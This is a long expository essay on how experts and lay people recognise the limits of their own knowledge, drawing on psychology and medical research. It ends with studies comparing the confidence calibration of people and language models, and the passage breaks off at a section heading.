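These figures count every letter, right or wrong. Among trials with the same number of right letters, Koriat found that students tended to be more confident when they had also reported more wrong ones, but they were less likely to recognise the string. The students apparently could not sense which letters were wrong, and judged by how many they had reported.

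Their predictions were still quite good, with an average gamma of 0.55. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, note that a count of the letters predicted recognition about as well, with a gamma of 0.58. The count worked because 89% of the letters that students reported were right. How much comes to mind is a good clue as long as most of it is correct.

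When most of the information people draw on is wrong, they can be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. In a 1976 study, Koriat asked people to match English antonyms with their translations in unrelated languages, and deliberately included many items for which people tended to choose the wrong translation. On those items, higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

An expert who borrows ideas from their own field could have the same problem. On Koriat's account, a chemist who can think of a lot to say about vitamin C as a molecule will feel better able to judge whether it cures colds than someone who can think of nothing, even if neither knows the answer.

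Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined the two clues. They think familiarity comes first. If the main name in a question is familiar, people search their memory, and whatever they find adds to the feeling of knowing. If the name is unfamiliar, they hardly search.

The idea came partly from two questions that researchers had put to Israeli participants. When asked which US state Yale University is in, nobody gave the right answer, but 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states in total. Those who gave no answer thought they had a 45% chance of recognising the right one, but only 8% did. Researchers asked another group the same question about the College of William and Mary. Nobody offered an answer, and people correctly felt that they didn't know. Both questions had the same 50 possible answers, but only the name "Yale" led people to consider them.

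Koriat and Levy-Sadot then tested 40 students on sets of four questions of roughly similar difficulty. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, and asked the same about an obscure ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. The students could name more composers than choreographers. Having more candidates made them more confident of picking the right one, although it ought to make someone less sure. This effect was much larger when the ballet or other subject was familiar. The students gave themselves a 49% chance of choosing the right answer out of four when the subject was familiar and 33% when it was not, compared with 25% for guessing at random.

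The question Roy Meadow faced would have seemed familiar to him, because it was about cot deaths and did not mention statistical independence. Squaring the figure then gave him an answer at once. We can't know what he felt, but neither the familiar topic nor the quick answer would have warned him that he had left his competence.

### How people know that they don't know

People asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents can immediately reply that they have no idea (Koriat, 1995). Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey explained such replies in a 1981 paper, which Ackerman quotes in *It's Time to Opt Out* (2026). In their account, people make a preliminary search for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they quickly say "don't know". If they find something, they examine it in detail, and say "don't know" slowly if it doesn't provide an answer.

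Material that only looks relevant can delay or prevent an admission of ignorance. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot, when researchers made questions more familiar without making the answers available, people took longer to say "don't know" and more often claimed to know. *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997), which they cite, extended this research to questions about stories.

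The fast response also seems to work better for facts than for problems that people have to solve, which include many of an expert's hard cases. Ackerman reanalysed an experiment in which people looked for a word that forms a phrase with each of three others. Participants who sometimes submitted a solution and sometimes answered "I don't know" took an average of 26 seconds to submit a solution and 44 seconds to answer "I don't know". They could tell that they were stuck, but usually only after trying for a while.

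If a wrong answer comes easily, people may never get stuck. On the word puzzles, people answered "I don't know" about 25% of the time, and 55% of the solutions they submitted were right. On a set of mathematics and logic problems designed to suggest a wrong answer, they answered "I don't know" only 7% of the time, even though their success rate was lower, at about 35%.

People sometimes treat their own ignorance as evidence. *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) describes a man who was sure he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon, because "it's not something that one would forget". He had no memory of a handshake and believed he would have remembered one, so he inferred that it had not happened.

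To study this inference, Gentner and Collins had 14 undergraduates rate how likely various things were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). For example, they rated how likely it was that someone who had seen an oriole and a starling had also seen a robin. The average rating across all items was 1.26. When the students learned that the person couldn't remember the event or fact, the average fell to −0.10 if the person knew little about the topic and −1.46 if the person was an expert. The students evidently assumed that an expert would have remembered.

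Experts can reasonably infer that something in their own field doesn't exist if they have never heard of it. If a tax lawyer has never heard of a tax on bicycles, there probably isn't one. But if the same lawyer has never heard of an exception to a rule in patent law, that is weak evidence that no exception exists. The lawyer may mistakenly be just as confident in the second case as in the first.

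Gentner and Collins's study casts doubt on one way experts might avoid this mistake. The researchers had suspected that people judge how much weight to give a gap in memory by noticing how many similar facts they can recall. If so, a lawyer who could recall hardly any patent law would have a warning that the subject was unfamiliar. Their second experiment ruled this out. The study does not show that experts make the mistake, because the students were judging imaginary people.

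### Reading and explaining

Experts who enter a new field can read about it first, but they also have to judge whether they have understood what they read. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) planted contradictions in short texts. One text said Americans' political preferences had become erratic, then ended by explaining why they were so stable. The 94 students in the experiment knew that some texts contained contradictions and had to look for them. After each text, they rated their understanding from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues defined an illusion of knowing as missing the contradiction and still giving a rating of 3 or 4.

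| | Contradiction worded as something already established | Contradiction worded as new information |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 6% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | 23% | 51% |

The proposed explanation is that readers try to match a phrase such as "this stability" to something earlier in the text, and notice when it doesn't fit. But they add new information without checking it against what they have read. Extra paragraphs give them more places to attach a sentence, so they are less likely to compare it with the one it contradicts. If this is right, someone reading in an unfamiliar field is at risk of missing contradictions, because much of what they read will be new to them.

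In these texts the contradictory sentences were next to each other. Before the main experiment, Glenberg and colleagues had tried a 1,600-word text in which a late passage contradicted something readers could infer from earlier ones. In two trials, 92% and 95% of readers were confident they understood the late passage. In interviews, nobody in the second group reported noticing the contradiction.

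The experiment doesn't test whether such illusions arise because smooth reading feels like understanding, as people often suppose, since it didn't vary how smoothly the texts read. The National Research Council's *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (1994) reviews more direct evidence from research on anagrams. People who had read the word "scarf" beforehand solved "fscar" faster, and then judged that it would be easier for other people too. They attributed their ease to the anagram rather than to having seen the answer.

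Telling people about this effect did not stop it. They corrected for it only when the researchers also had them check whether each solution was a word they had read earlier. Another group saw every solution first, so they had to judge difficulty by rules, such as that uncommon words are hard. This group judged even less accurately than the people whose sense of ease was misleading. An expert who distrusts a feeling of familiarity therefore needs a better basis for judgment, and may not have one in a field they don't know.

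Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987), in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, concluded that readers probably judge their comprehension of a text by how familiar they are with its general subject, instead of by what they learned from it. Their judgments were more accurate when they first took a practice test, which can replace familiarity as the basis for judgment.

Explaining something aloud is another test of whether it is familiar. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Waytz, 2017) gives the example of a refrigerator. Most people would say they understand how one works, but would fall silent or stammer if asked to explain it step by step. When people try to give a detailed explanation, they discover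 the gaps and lower their estimate of how much they understand.

Experts have this illusion too, even in their own subjects. *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) found that people with more education overestimated how well they could explain topics related to what they had studied in depth, but judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar. They may have remembered that they once understood the subject and not noticed how much they had forgotten, though the finding doesn't establish the cause. Fisher and Keil identified this kind of expertise by what people had studied, so the result may not apply to professionals who explain their subject every day.

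### When a question looks like home ground

If people judge their competence by how familiar a question feels and how much comes to mind, they should get less warning the more the question looks like part of their own field. Experts should therefore notice the limits of their competence more easily in distant fields than in neighbouring ones that share their vocabulary, or on hard cases that resemble routine ones.

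The evidence mostly supports the prediction about unfamiliar-looking questions. Students who knew little about baseball expected low scores on texts about it, and physics and music students reacted to the name of the other subject. In the study of IT professionals and students, people widened their ranges enough for unfamiliar percentages but not for unfamiliar quantities, so people can recognize that they should be less sure about something unfamiliar but misjudge how much less.

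Some evidence also supports the prediction about familiar-looking questions. Seeing easy finance terms made people more likely to claim they knew an invented one. Bradley's students were more confident in their wrong answers in the subjects they knew best, and specialist doctors favoured diagnoses from their own specialty.

Two results count against the idea that expertise weakens the signal that something is unfamiliar. If it did, experts should be worse than nonexperts at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but Han and Dunning found that both groups were about equally poor at this. Knowing more about baseball also didn't make students any worse at telling which texts they had understood. The signal could still be weak for everyone.

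The laboratory tasks are another counterexample. Every problem in Schunn and colleagues' experiment looked like arithmetic, and Koriat's letter strings all looked equally strange, but people could still tell fairly well which ones they knew. They were responding to the particular numbers or to the letters they could recall, so a question of a familiar kind can still feel unfamiliar in its details. A doctor might similarly notice that a patient has an odd combination of ordinary symptoms, but would get no such warning from a rare hip condition that looks exactly like joint wear.

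A better version of the prediction is that the signal fails when a question brings plausible but wrong information to mind. This is more likely when the question uses familiar terms, but it can happen with any question, as the Israeli students' guesses about Yale illustrate. The most direct test would be to give established experts questions from a neighbouring field and vary how much of the wording they recognise, but none of these experiments did this.

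The revised prediction also explains why attempting an answer helps only in some cases. The physics and music students judged themselves much more accurately after trying a question, and people who try to explain how a refrigerator works soon find that they can't. In both cases the attempt can reveal that something is missing. Meadow's attempt gave him a definite number, so it didn't reveal that anything was missing.

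## Whether people act on their doubts

An expert who senses a gap in their knowledge still has to act on it. They might only hesitate, or they might give a vaguer answer, say "I don't know" or pass the question to someone else. Nelson and Narens call sensing the gap "monitoring" and acting on it "control".

### Doubt that listeners can hear

People often let their doubts show in how they speak. In 1993, the psychologists Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark asked people questions and compared how they answered with their feeling of knowing. According to a summary by Yilmaz and colleagues, people who were less confident in their answers spoke less fluently. Speakers also paused for longer after "um" than after "uh". Barr (2010) notes in *The Role of Fillers* that they may use "um" to warn of a major delay and "uh" of a minor one.

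Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated the experiment with general-knowledge questions and then tested whether listeners notice these cues. Listeners do notice them and can use them to estimate fairly well how sure the speaker is.

So a colleague who is listening may be able to tell which answers to check, even if the expert never says "I'm not sure". But listeners pick up how sure the speaker feels, even when that feeling is wrong. If a question seems familiar and a wrong answer comes to mind at once, the speaker will probably sound sure of it. The cues also disappear in writing.

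### Declining to answer

People have mostly done well in experiments that let them decline to answer. In a procedure that Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith developed in the 1990s, people answer general-knowledge questions, such as which chemical process forms glucose in a plant cell. They lose money for wrong answers but not for declining. They then go through the questions again and must answer every one. Fraundorf and colleagues report that people are much less likely to be right on the questions they had declined, so people can tell to some extent which answers to hold back.

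Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) describe a milder option than declining to answer, which is to answer less precisely. Someone who is unsure when the Berlin Wall fell can say "between 1985 and 1995" instead of "1989". A doctor can say that an infection will clear up in two to eight weeks instead of in five weeks. Both options make the answers people give more accurate, but they tell the listener less.

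Declining to answer can withhold many right answers. Suppose our hypothetical tax lawyer declined all 40 patent questions. The share of the lawyer's answers that were right would rise from 76% to 90%, but the lawyer would withhold 22 right answers to avoid 18 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether the client can ask a patent lawyer instead.

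Most people who answer surveys have no money at stake. Simone Lackner and colleagues (2023) analysed four large surveys of scientific knowledge, with about 90,000 questionnaires from Europe and the United States over 30 years. People could answer "true", "false" or "don't know". According to a press release from the Portuguese research institute LIP, *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), the researchers measured overconfidence as the ratio of wrong answers to "don't know" answers. Someone who knew exactly what they didn't know would choose "don't know" whenever they would otherwise have answered wrongly.

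By this measure, overconfidence was highest among people with intermediate knowledge. In Nautilus's *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), Joana Gonçalves-Sá, who led the study, said that people with very little or a lot of knowledge were more likely to answer "don't know". She also said that men were more likely than women to never give that answer.

The format of the questions could explain part of the peak. Suppose two people who know nothing about science answer 12 true-or-false questions. One answers "don't know" every time and scores zero. The other guesses and gets about six right and six wrong. The guesser seems to have intermediate knowledge and to be as overconfident as the measure allows, despite knowing no more than the other person. Guessing is also sensible when a wrong answer isn't penalized, so the guesser may not believe the answers.

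Lackner and colleagues partly answer this with a new survey that used two direct measures of confidence. These also indicated that confidence grows faster than knowledge. Guessing is a less likely explanation for that result, because a person who guesses can still report being unsure. They caution that their original measure may not work for subjects other than science, or for surveys that penalise wrong answers heavily.

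This result is concerning because experts often have intermediate knowledge of neighbouring fields. But the surveys covered the general public, and most respondents had no professional reputation to protect and no specialist to pass the question to.

### Betting on a familiar subject

Bets give people a reason to act on their doubts, because ignoring a doubt can lose them money. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, asked 110 psychology students to rate their knowledge of politics and of football. They recruited as "experts" 23 students who considered themselves strong in one subject and weak in the other.

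The students predicted the winners of 20 football games and of 20 states in the 1988 US presidential election, and said how likely each prediction was to be right. Heath and Tversky then offered them sets of three bets that should have been equally attractive. For example, a student who was 70% sure of both a political prediction and a football prediction could bet on either one, or on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. The students ranked the bets in each set, knowing that they would play some of them for money.

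| Bet | Average rank (1 = most attractive) | Share that would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction in the student's strong subject | 1.64 | 60% |
| Lottery | 2.12 | 69% |
| Prediction in the student's weak subject | 2.23 | 64% |

The students avoided betting on their weak subject, which was wise because the lottery won more often. They most liked betting on their strong subject, which was the worst of the three choices. They were overconfident in both subjects, but more so in the strong one.

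All three bets in a set had the same stated chance of winning, so the students' caution did not come from thinking that their predictions in the weak subject were less likely to be right. In another experiment, Heath and Tversky asked Stanford students how much a bet with a $15 prize was worth to them. Some priced a bet that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates lived in campus housing, at a median of $7.50, and others priced the opposite bet, at a median of $10. For a similar pair of bets about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the medians were $3 and $7. One bet in each pair had to win, so doubts about which one cannot explain why the students valued both Nevada bets less. Across 12 such comparisons, they paid nearly 20% more for bets on the familiar subject.

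Heath and Tversky's explanation is about credit and blame. People who know football can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset, whereas people who don't know football look lucky when right and ignorant when wrong. If this is correct, an expert might decline a question from another field to avoid looking foolish, even without any particular doubt about the answer. The same motive would encourage experts to take risks in their own field, where their reputation offers some protection.

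Later experiments support part of this account. Don Moore (2010) and his co-authors separated people's sense of competence from other features of these bets, such as whether people could control the outcome, and found that competence still mattered. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people were reluctant to bet on a vague prospect when they could compare it with a clearer one, or compare themselves with someone who knew more. This reluctance seemed to disappear when they considered the vague prospect by itself.

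This may matter for experts who leave their field. A chemist may be more willing to give an opinion about cancer to a journalist who phones them at home than on a panel with a cancer specialist, whose presence is a constant reminder that someone else knows more.

### Doctors with difficult cases

Doctors can act on a doubt as part of their job by ordering another test, looking something up or referring the patient. Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues (2013) tested whether they do so when a case is hard. They gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. One of the harder cases was a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue, aching joints and shoulder pain, according to CRICO's patient safety podcast *Bold and Wrong*. The doctors received the information in stages, and at each stage they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 0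 to 10. Before seeing the decisive test results, they said what further help they would want.

They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If we treat the ratings as percentages, which they were not strictly meant to be, confidence fell by 8 points and accuracy by almost 50. This gives a sensitivity to difficulty of 0.16, about half that of the people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had trained.

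More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. When cases were harder, doctors asked for more reference materials but not for more second opinions or referrals, according to Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval*. Singh told CRICO that doctors did not seek help when they most needed it, but this is true only of help from other people.

This looks mainly like a failure of monitoring, because the doctors' confidence hardly fell and so they had little doubt to act on. But the cases were on paper, and no patient would suffer from a wrong answer. In a clinic, the doctor could also have seen the man again a week later and noticed that he was not improving.

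Doctors who feel doubt seem to act on it, at least by their own account. In *Laboratory test result interpretation for primary care doctors in South Africa*, 67% of the doctors surveyed said they always double-checked with a colleague or an electronic source when they doubted a decision, and 84% found it very useful to discuss a difficult or unusual case with a specialist. People tend to describe their own habits generously, but research in emergency departments also suggests that doctors act on doubt. The number of tests and other diagnostic resources they used depended most on how acutely ill the patient was and how confident the doctor felt, and not on how busy the department was.

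Charles Friedman and colleagues (2005) more directly studied the decision to seek help. They gave long, difficult case descriptions to senior medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and experienced internists on a medical faculty. After each diagnosis, participants rated on a four-point scale whether they would ask for further help. The researchers counted a rating as matching the diagnosis if the participant felt no need for help and was right, or wanted help and was wrong.

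According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005), the ratings matched in 64% of cases for the faculty, 63% for the residents and 78% for the students. Friedman explained the students' better result by saying that the cases were too hard for them and they knew it. The students got more than 60% of the cases wrong, so a student who asked for help every time would also have had a match rate above 60%. Their 78% may therefore reflect a general belief that they were not ready for such cases more than an awareness of which ones they had got wrong.

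We can also calculate from the published percentages how often the doctors wanted help when they were wrong and when they were right. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* gives comparable figures from a separate experiment on how often internal medicine residents wanted to consult outside resources.

| | Wanted help when wrong | Wanted help when right |
|---|---|---|
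| Friedman's faculty internists | about 74% | about 46% |
| Friedman's residents | about 73% | about 50% |
| Residents in the separate experiment | 68% | 59% |

The faculty in Friedman's study diagnosed half of the cases correctly. In 100 such cases, they would ask for help with about 60, including about 37 of the 50 they got wrong. If they chose 60 cases at random, they would include only 30 of their errors. They were therefore better than chance at choosing when to ask for help, but they still would not ask about roughly a quarter of their errors.

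Friedman's doctors also asked for help with many diagnoses that were already right. This takes up other people's time, and Friedman pointed out that it can do harm if the advice leads the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. His doctors were more often too doubtful than too sure, whereas Meyer's doctors were far too sure on the hard cases. But Meyer's hard cases were much harder, and Friedman asked doctors whether they wanted help, not how confident they were. A doctor can be fairly confident and still want a second opinion.

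The residents in the separate experiment are a better example of people who notice something and don't act on it. They rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and said they had put more effort into them, both by fairly large margins. Yet they wanted outside help with those cases only 9 percentage points more often, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They may not have taken the extra effort as a sign that they were wrong. Since they wanted help in 63% of cases anyway, they may also have been asking out of habit.

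### One case at a time

Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr think the ability doctors need most is recognizing which cases call for care. This depends on what researchers call self-monitoring, which means judging how well one is handling the current case rather than rating one's skill in general.

General self-ratings correlate weakly with other measures of performance, a finding that Eva, Cunnington and colleagues call ubiquitous in *How Can I Know What I Don't Know?*. Eva and Regehr found better results when they looked at what people did during a test. People took longer over questions they went on to get wrong, could avoid questions they were likely to get wrong, and chose subjects in a sensible order when given a choice.

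Medical students and doctors also act on their doubts in examinations. Agrawal, Norman and Eva let medical students attempt or defer each multiple-choice question and found that they judged their chances accurately. When the students reviewed the test, they spent 8.3 seconds on a question they had got wrong and 4.0 seconds on one they had got right, and they paid particular attention to questions where they had misjudged whether to answer. McConnell, Regehr and colleagues (2012) found that candidates in a high-stakes medical examination adjusted their behaviour question by question. The candidates who did best also monitored themselves most accurately, as Kruger and Dunning would expect.

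In *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2026) taught ultrasound to 141 medical students in Switzerland. Each student then examined six organs while an expert scored their work out of 50. After each organ, the student rated their confidence in their work from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence went with an expert score about three points higher.

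Six months later, the students' median score had fallen slightly, from 36.0 to 34.3, and they were slightly less confident. The correlation between students' average confidence and their average scores had risen from 0.50 to 0.69. Better students were therefore more confident, but this doesn't show that each student knew which organ they had examined badly. In an earlier study with X-rays, students' accuracy fell over two weeks but their certainty did not. Hautz and colleagues suggest that confidence may take longer than skill to decline, which would leave people overconfident for a while after they stop practising.

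These results seem to conflict with Meyer's, because doctors knew which examination questions to skip but did not notice when they had misdiagnosed a patient. This may be because many examination questions ask for facts, and people notice a missing fact more easily than a wrong diagnosis that comes readily to mind. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* fits this explanation. Feedback helped align interns' confidence with their accuracy on easy cases but made no difference on difficult ones.

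In that study, the interns' confidence fell from 6.3 to 5.4 out of 10 on difficult cases, while their accuracy fell from 65% to 40%. They had some sense that they were more likely to be wrong on these cases, but much less than they needed.

### Surgeons who slow down

Surgeons do much of their work automatically and can't hand over the patient every time they have a doubt. *Slowing down when you should* (2007), a review of research on attention and expertise, argues that a critical part of expert judgement is knowing when to switch from quick, automatic work to slower, more deliberate work. The review proposed this as a theory, and the evidence from surgeons came later.

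Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, interviewed 28 surgeons from various specialties and observed five surgeons operating on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, for 147 hours across 29 operations. They saw surgeons slow down in four ways, ranging from stopping the operation altogether to "fine-tuning", which meant attending to a minor problem while carrying on.

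Surgeons sometimes stayed in automatic mode when they should have slowed down, which Moulton and colleagues call drifting. This led to errors and near misses. A surgeon who drifts has failed to recognize that a case within their own field is hard. Because the operation continues at its usual pace, the rest of the team may not notice either.

This is good evidence that skilled professionals can adjust during a task, because the researchers watched real operations. But they described what surgeons do and did not measure how often surgeons slowed down when they needed to. Surgeons who knew they were being watched may also have been more careful than usual. Slowing down is one of the easier ways to act on a doubt, since a surgeon can do it without telling anyone.

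### What keeps people quiet

Asking for help is harder because it involves another person. Fraundorf and colleagues report that people are generally more likely to consult outside sources when they are less confident, but that some don't seek help even when their confidence is low. They suggest that this is partly because people fear how colleagues and supervisors will judge them. This fear may be stronger among people from disadvantaged groups, who may worry that asking will confirm a stereotype that they are less able. Asking can also take time, although at least one study found that the time required made no difference.

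This could explain why Meyer's doctors wanted more reference materials for the harder cases but not more second opinions. A doctor can look something up in private. But they were not asked why, and they may simply have thought a reference book was enough.

Experts may also worry about what clients will think. In-Mind's *When conversations flow* cites Brennan and Williams's finding that listeners judge people to be more knowledgeable when they answer at once. An "um" or a long silence that helps a colleague decide what to check can therefore also make the speaker look less competent. According to CRICO's podcast, a confident doctor reassures worried patients and gives direction to their care. Scientific American describes "sticking to your guns" as an ingrained part of medical culture.

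The finding about pauses comes from listeners who were judging how much a speaker knew, not choosing a doctor or a lawyer. They were partly right to mark hesitant speakers down, because hesitant speakers usually do know less. The finding therefore does not show that clients prefer confident advisers and punish honest ones, although experts often infer this from it. An adviser can also express a lot of uncertainty without hesitating, for example by saying at once that a treatment works in about six patients out of ten.

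Some evidence also counts against the idea that people hide their doubts from an audience. In *Fillers as Signals* (2014), people answered questions from either a human or a computer, and they said "um" and "uh" much more often to the human. If they had mainly wanted to appear knowledgeable, they should have hesitated less in front of a person who could judge them. In a second experiment, the mere presence of another person did not explain the large difference, so speakers may use these sounds partly to tell a listener that an answer is coming. The intelligence analysts in the previous research on feedback were also most underconfident where they probably expected the most scrutiny. Experts may hedge more when their audience will check the answer later than when it only sees them give it.

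Heath and Tversky accept that experts are probably more embarrassed than novices when they get something wrong that they are supposed to know. But when a question calls for an educated guess, experts can more easily defend a wrong answer. This suggests that specialists have little to lose by guessing confidently about an uncertain future, but a lot to lose by admitting ignorance of a basic fact in their own subject. An orthopaedic surgeon, by contrast, loses nothing by saying that someone else should treat a child's elbow.

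Friedman concluded that software designed to support doctors' decisions should sometimes offer advice without being asked. A program that waits for a request avoids interrupting doctors with advice they don't need, but it can't help when a doctor is wrong and feels sure. Unrequested advice is one of the outside checks that can work when the expert has no doubt.

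## People and language models on the same questions

Since 2025, several teams have compared the accuracy and confidence of people and language models on the same or similar questions. None tested established experts on questions from a neighbouring field, so their results are about people in general. Newer versions have since replaced all the models whose confidence they measured.

### Being sure of a single answer

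Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1, and Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2. They also recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each person ten questions from a set of 2,000. Both people and models rated how likely each of their answers was to be right.

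People got 66% of the questions right and thought they had got 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, and o1 was slightly more accurate. But the models overestimated their accuracy by anywhere from 20 points (o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5). All five models were about equally confident, although their accuracy varied widely.

When their stated confidence was 100%, people and the three best models were about equally accurate, with people right 81% of the time and the models 80% to 86%. At lower confidence, accuracy fell faster for GPT-4o and o1 than for people. A 10-point drop in these models' confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. At 90% confidence, they would therefore have been right only about 55% to 61% of the time, compared with about 76% for people. People who stated 50% were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident at that level.

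Sun and colleagues suggest that a person may see that a question is about a Roman emperor and realise that she knows little Roman history. They argue that a model has no mechanism for detecting that its training left out other Roman figures. The person's clue in their example is the name of the subject, which the physics and music students also seem to have relied on.

The steep drop in accuracy also made the models' confidence informative. Someone who knew the pattern could treat an answer GPT-4o gave at 90% confidence as almost a guess, just as the tax lawyer's colleague learned to recheck answers given at 85%. In a second experiment, people who did not know the pattern answered first, then saw a model's answer and could revise their own. Seeing the model's answer made them 5.6 to 7 points more accurate. But their overconfidence, which had been about 4 points, rose by 4.2 points if they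 saw only the answer and by 7.6 if they also saw the model's confidence. When the model was only 80% to 90% confident, its answers made people more confident but not more accurate.

People in the first experiment were not especially good at spotting their own errors either. They rated nearly 35% of their answers as 50:50. In 100 answers, 34 would be wrong, and the 35 rated 50:50 would include about 16 of those errors, compared with 12 in a random selection of 35. People gave no clear warning about the other half of their errors.

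### Before and after a task

Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to estimate their scores before and after a task. Cash describes the method in an interview with Cruz in *The overconfidence of LLMs*. The tasks were predicting American football games, predicting Oscar winners, identifying what someone had tried to draw, and answering two sets of trivia questions whose answers were not on the internet. Participants usually saw a few practice questions and then predicted how many they would get right. They rated their confidence after each answer and estimated their total at the end, without any feedback.

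The researchers tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Bard (later renamed Gemini), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku over two years. People and models were both overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates. According to Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash gave the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and then estimate about 16. The models tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14. (ChatGPT identified 12.5, about as many as people did.)

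But the models did slightly better than people at giving higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones. Cash told Cruz that both did poorly and that the models were perhaps "slightly less bad".

Oppenheimer attributes the difference in the totals to people remembering how hard a task felt, a feeling that models lack. That explains why the models did not lower their estimates, but not why they told right answers from wrong ones as well as people did. The models may have had some information about individual answers that they did not use when estimating a total. If so, asking a model about each answer separately is a better way to find out which ones to check.

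A more recent paper, *The Shared Word* (2026), gave people and models Dutch word puzzles in which one answer has to fit several clues. The best human solver left a line blank when no answer seemed good enough. Two strong models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, also left blanks, but only because they reached the limit on how much text they could generate. By then they were mostly returning to the same few answers.

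The human chose to stop, while the models stopped only because they reached the limit. A model that keeps returning to the same candidates without settling on one may have some signal that none of them fits, but no tendency to report it. In Nelson and Narens's terms, that would be monitoring without control. However, the comparison of blanks involves only one person, and it doesn't measure the models' confidence in the answers they did give.

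### When the questions get harder

Experts face harder questions when they enter a new field, so it matters how much their confidence falls as difficulty rises. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice science questions at high-school, college and expert level. They compared the results with those of people in Moore and Healy's 2008 study. The questions from that study were not available, so the models answered different ones. Like people, the models were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did.

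With ordinary prompting, GPT-4o got 95% of the high-school biology questions right and 35% of the expert-level chemistry questions. If nearly all of its calibration error in chemistry was overconfidence, the published calibration errors imply that its confidence fell by roughly 8 to 14 points while its accuracy fell by 60. Its sensitivity to difficulty was therefore about 0.14 to 0.24, on the scale where 1 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy. The internists whom Meyer and colleagues tested on easier and harder cases scored about 0.16, which is within that range.

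Xu and colleagues then asked the models only how many of ten questions they could answer, and collected the answers separately. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 48.5 to 16.1 points. GPT-4o judged itself more accurately when it didn't attempt the questions, unlike the physics and music students, whose self-judgments were more accurate after an attempt. Xu and colleagues suspect that producing an answer dominates the model's processing, so it defaults to a typical level of confidence.

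In one experiment, language models stated more confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, though their accuracy was similar. So their stated confidence partly reflected the role they were given.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The team, which included Don Moore, published its analysis plan in advance and used methods from research on human confidence, but tested no people. Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The other six were chat models: Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

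Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their answers were right 79% of the time. The models were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, which were among the hardest questions.

One of the six sets was a new test called LifeEval. A model is given a person's sex and current age, then estimates the age at which they will die and the chance that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real chance. The models overestimated their chance of being within one year (34%, when the real chance was 10%) and underestimated their chance of being within 20 years (81%, when the real chance was 92%).

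| LifeEval | Stated confidence | Real chance of being right | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | about 0.83 |
| Chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | about 0.27 |

The last column is an estimate from the published relationship between difficulty and overconfidence. On Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trivia questions, untrained people scored 0.37 and calibration researchers scored 0.60. The tasks are too different for a ranking, but the reasoning models clearly varied their stated confidence with difficulty.

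LifeEval may overstate how well the models recognize hard questions, because wording such as "within one year" signals the difficulty. The logic problems gave no such clue, and the models were overconfident on them. Michael and colleagues also excluded 54 replies in which a model hedged with words like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them, although a user would want to see that kind of uncertainty.

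### Where models make their errors

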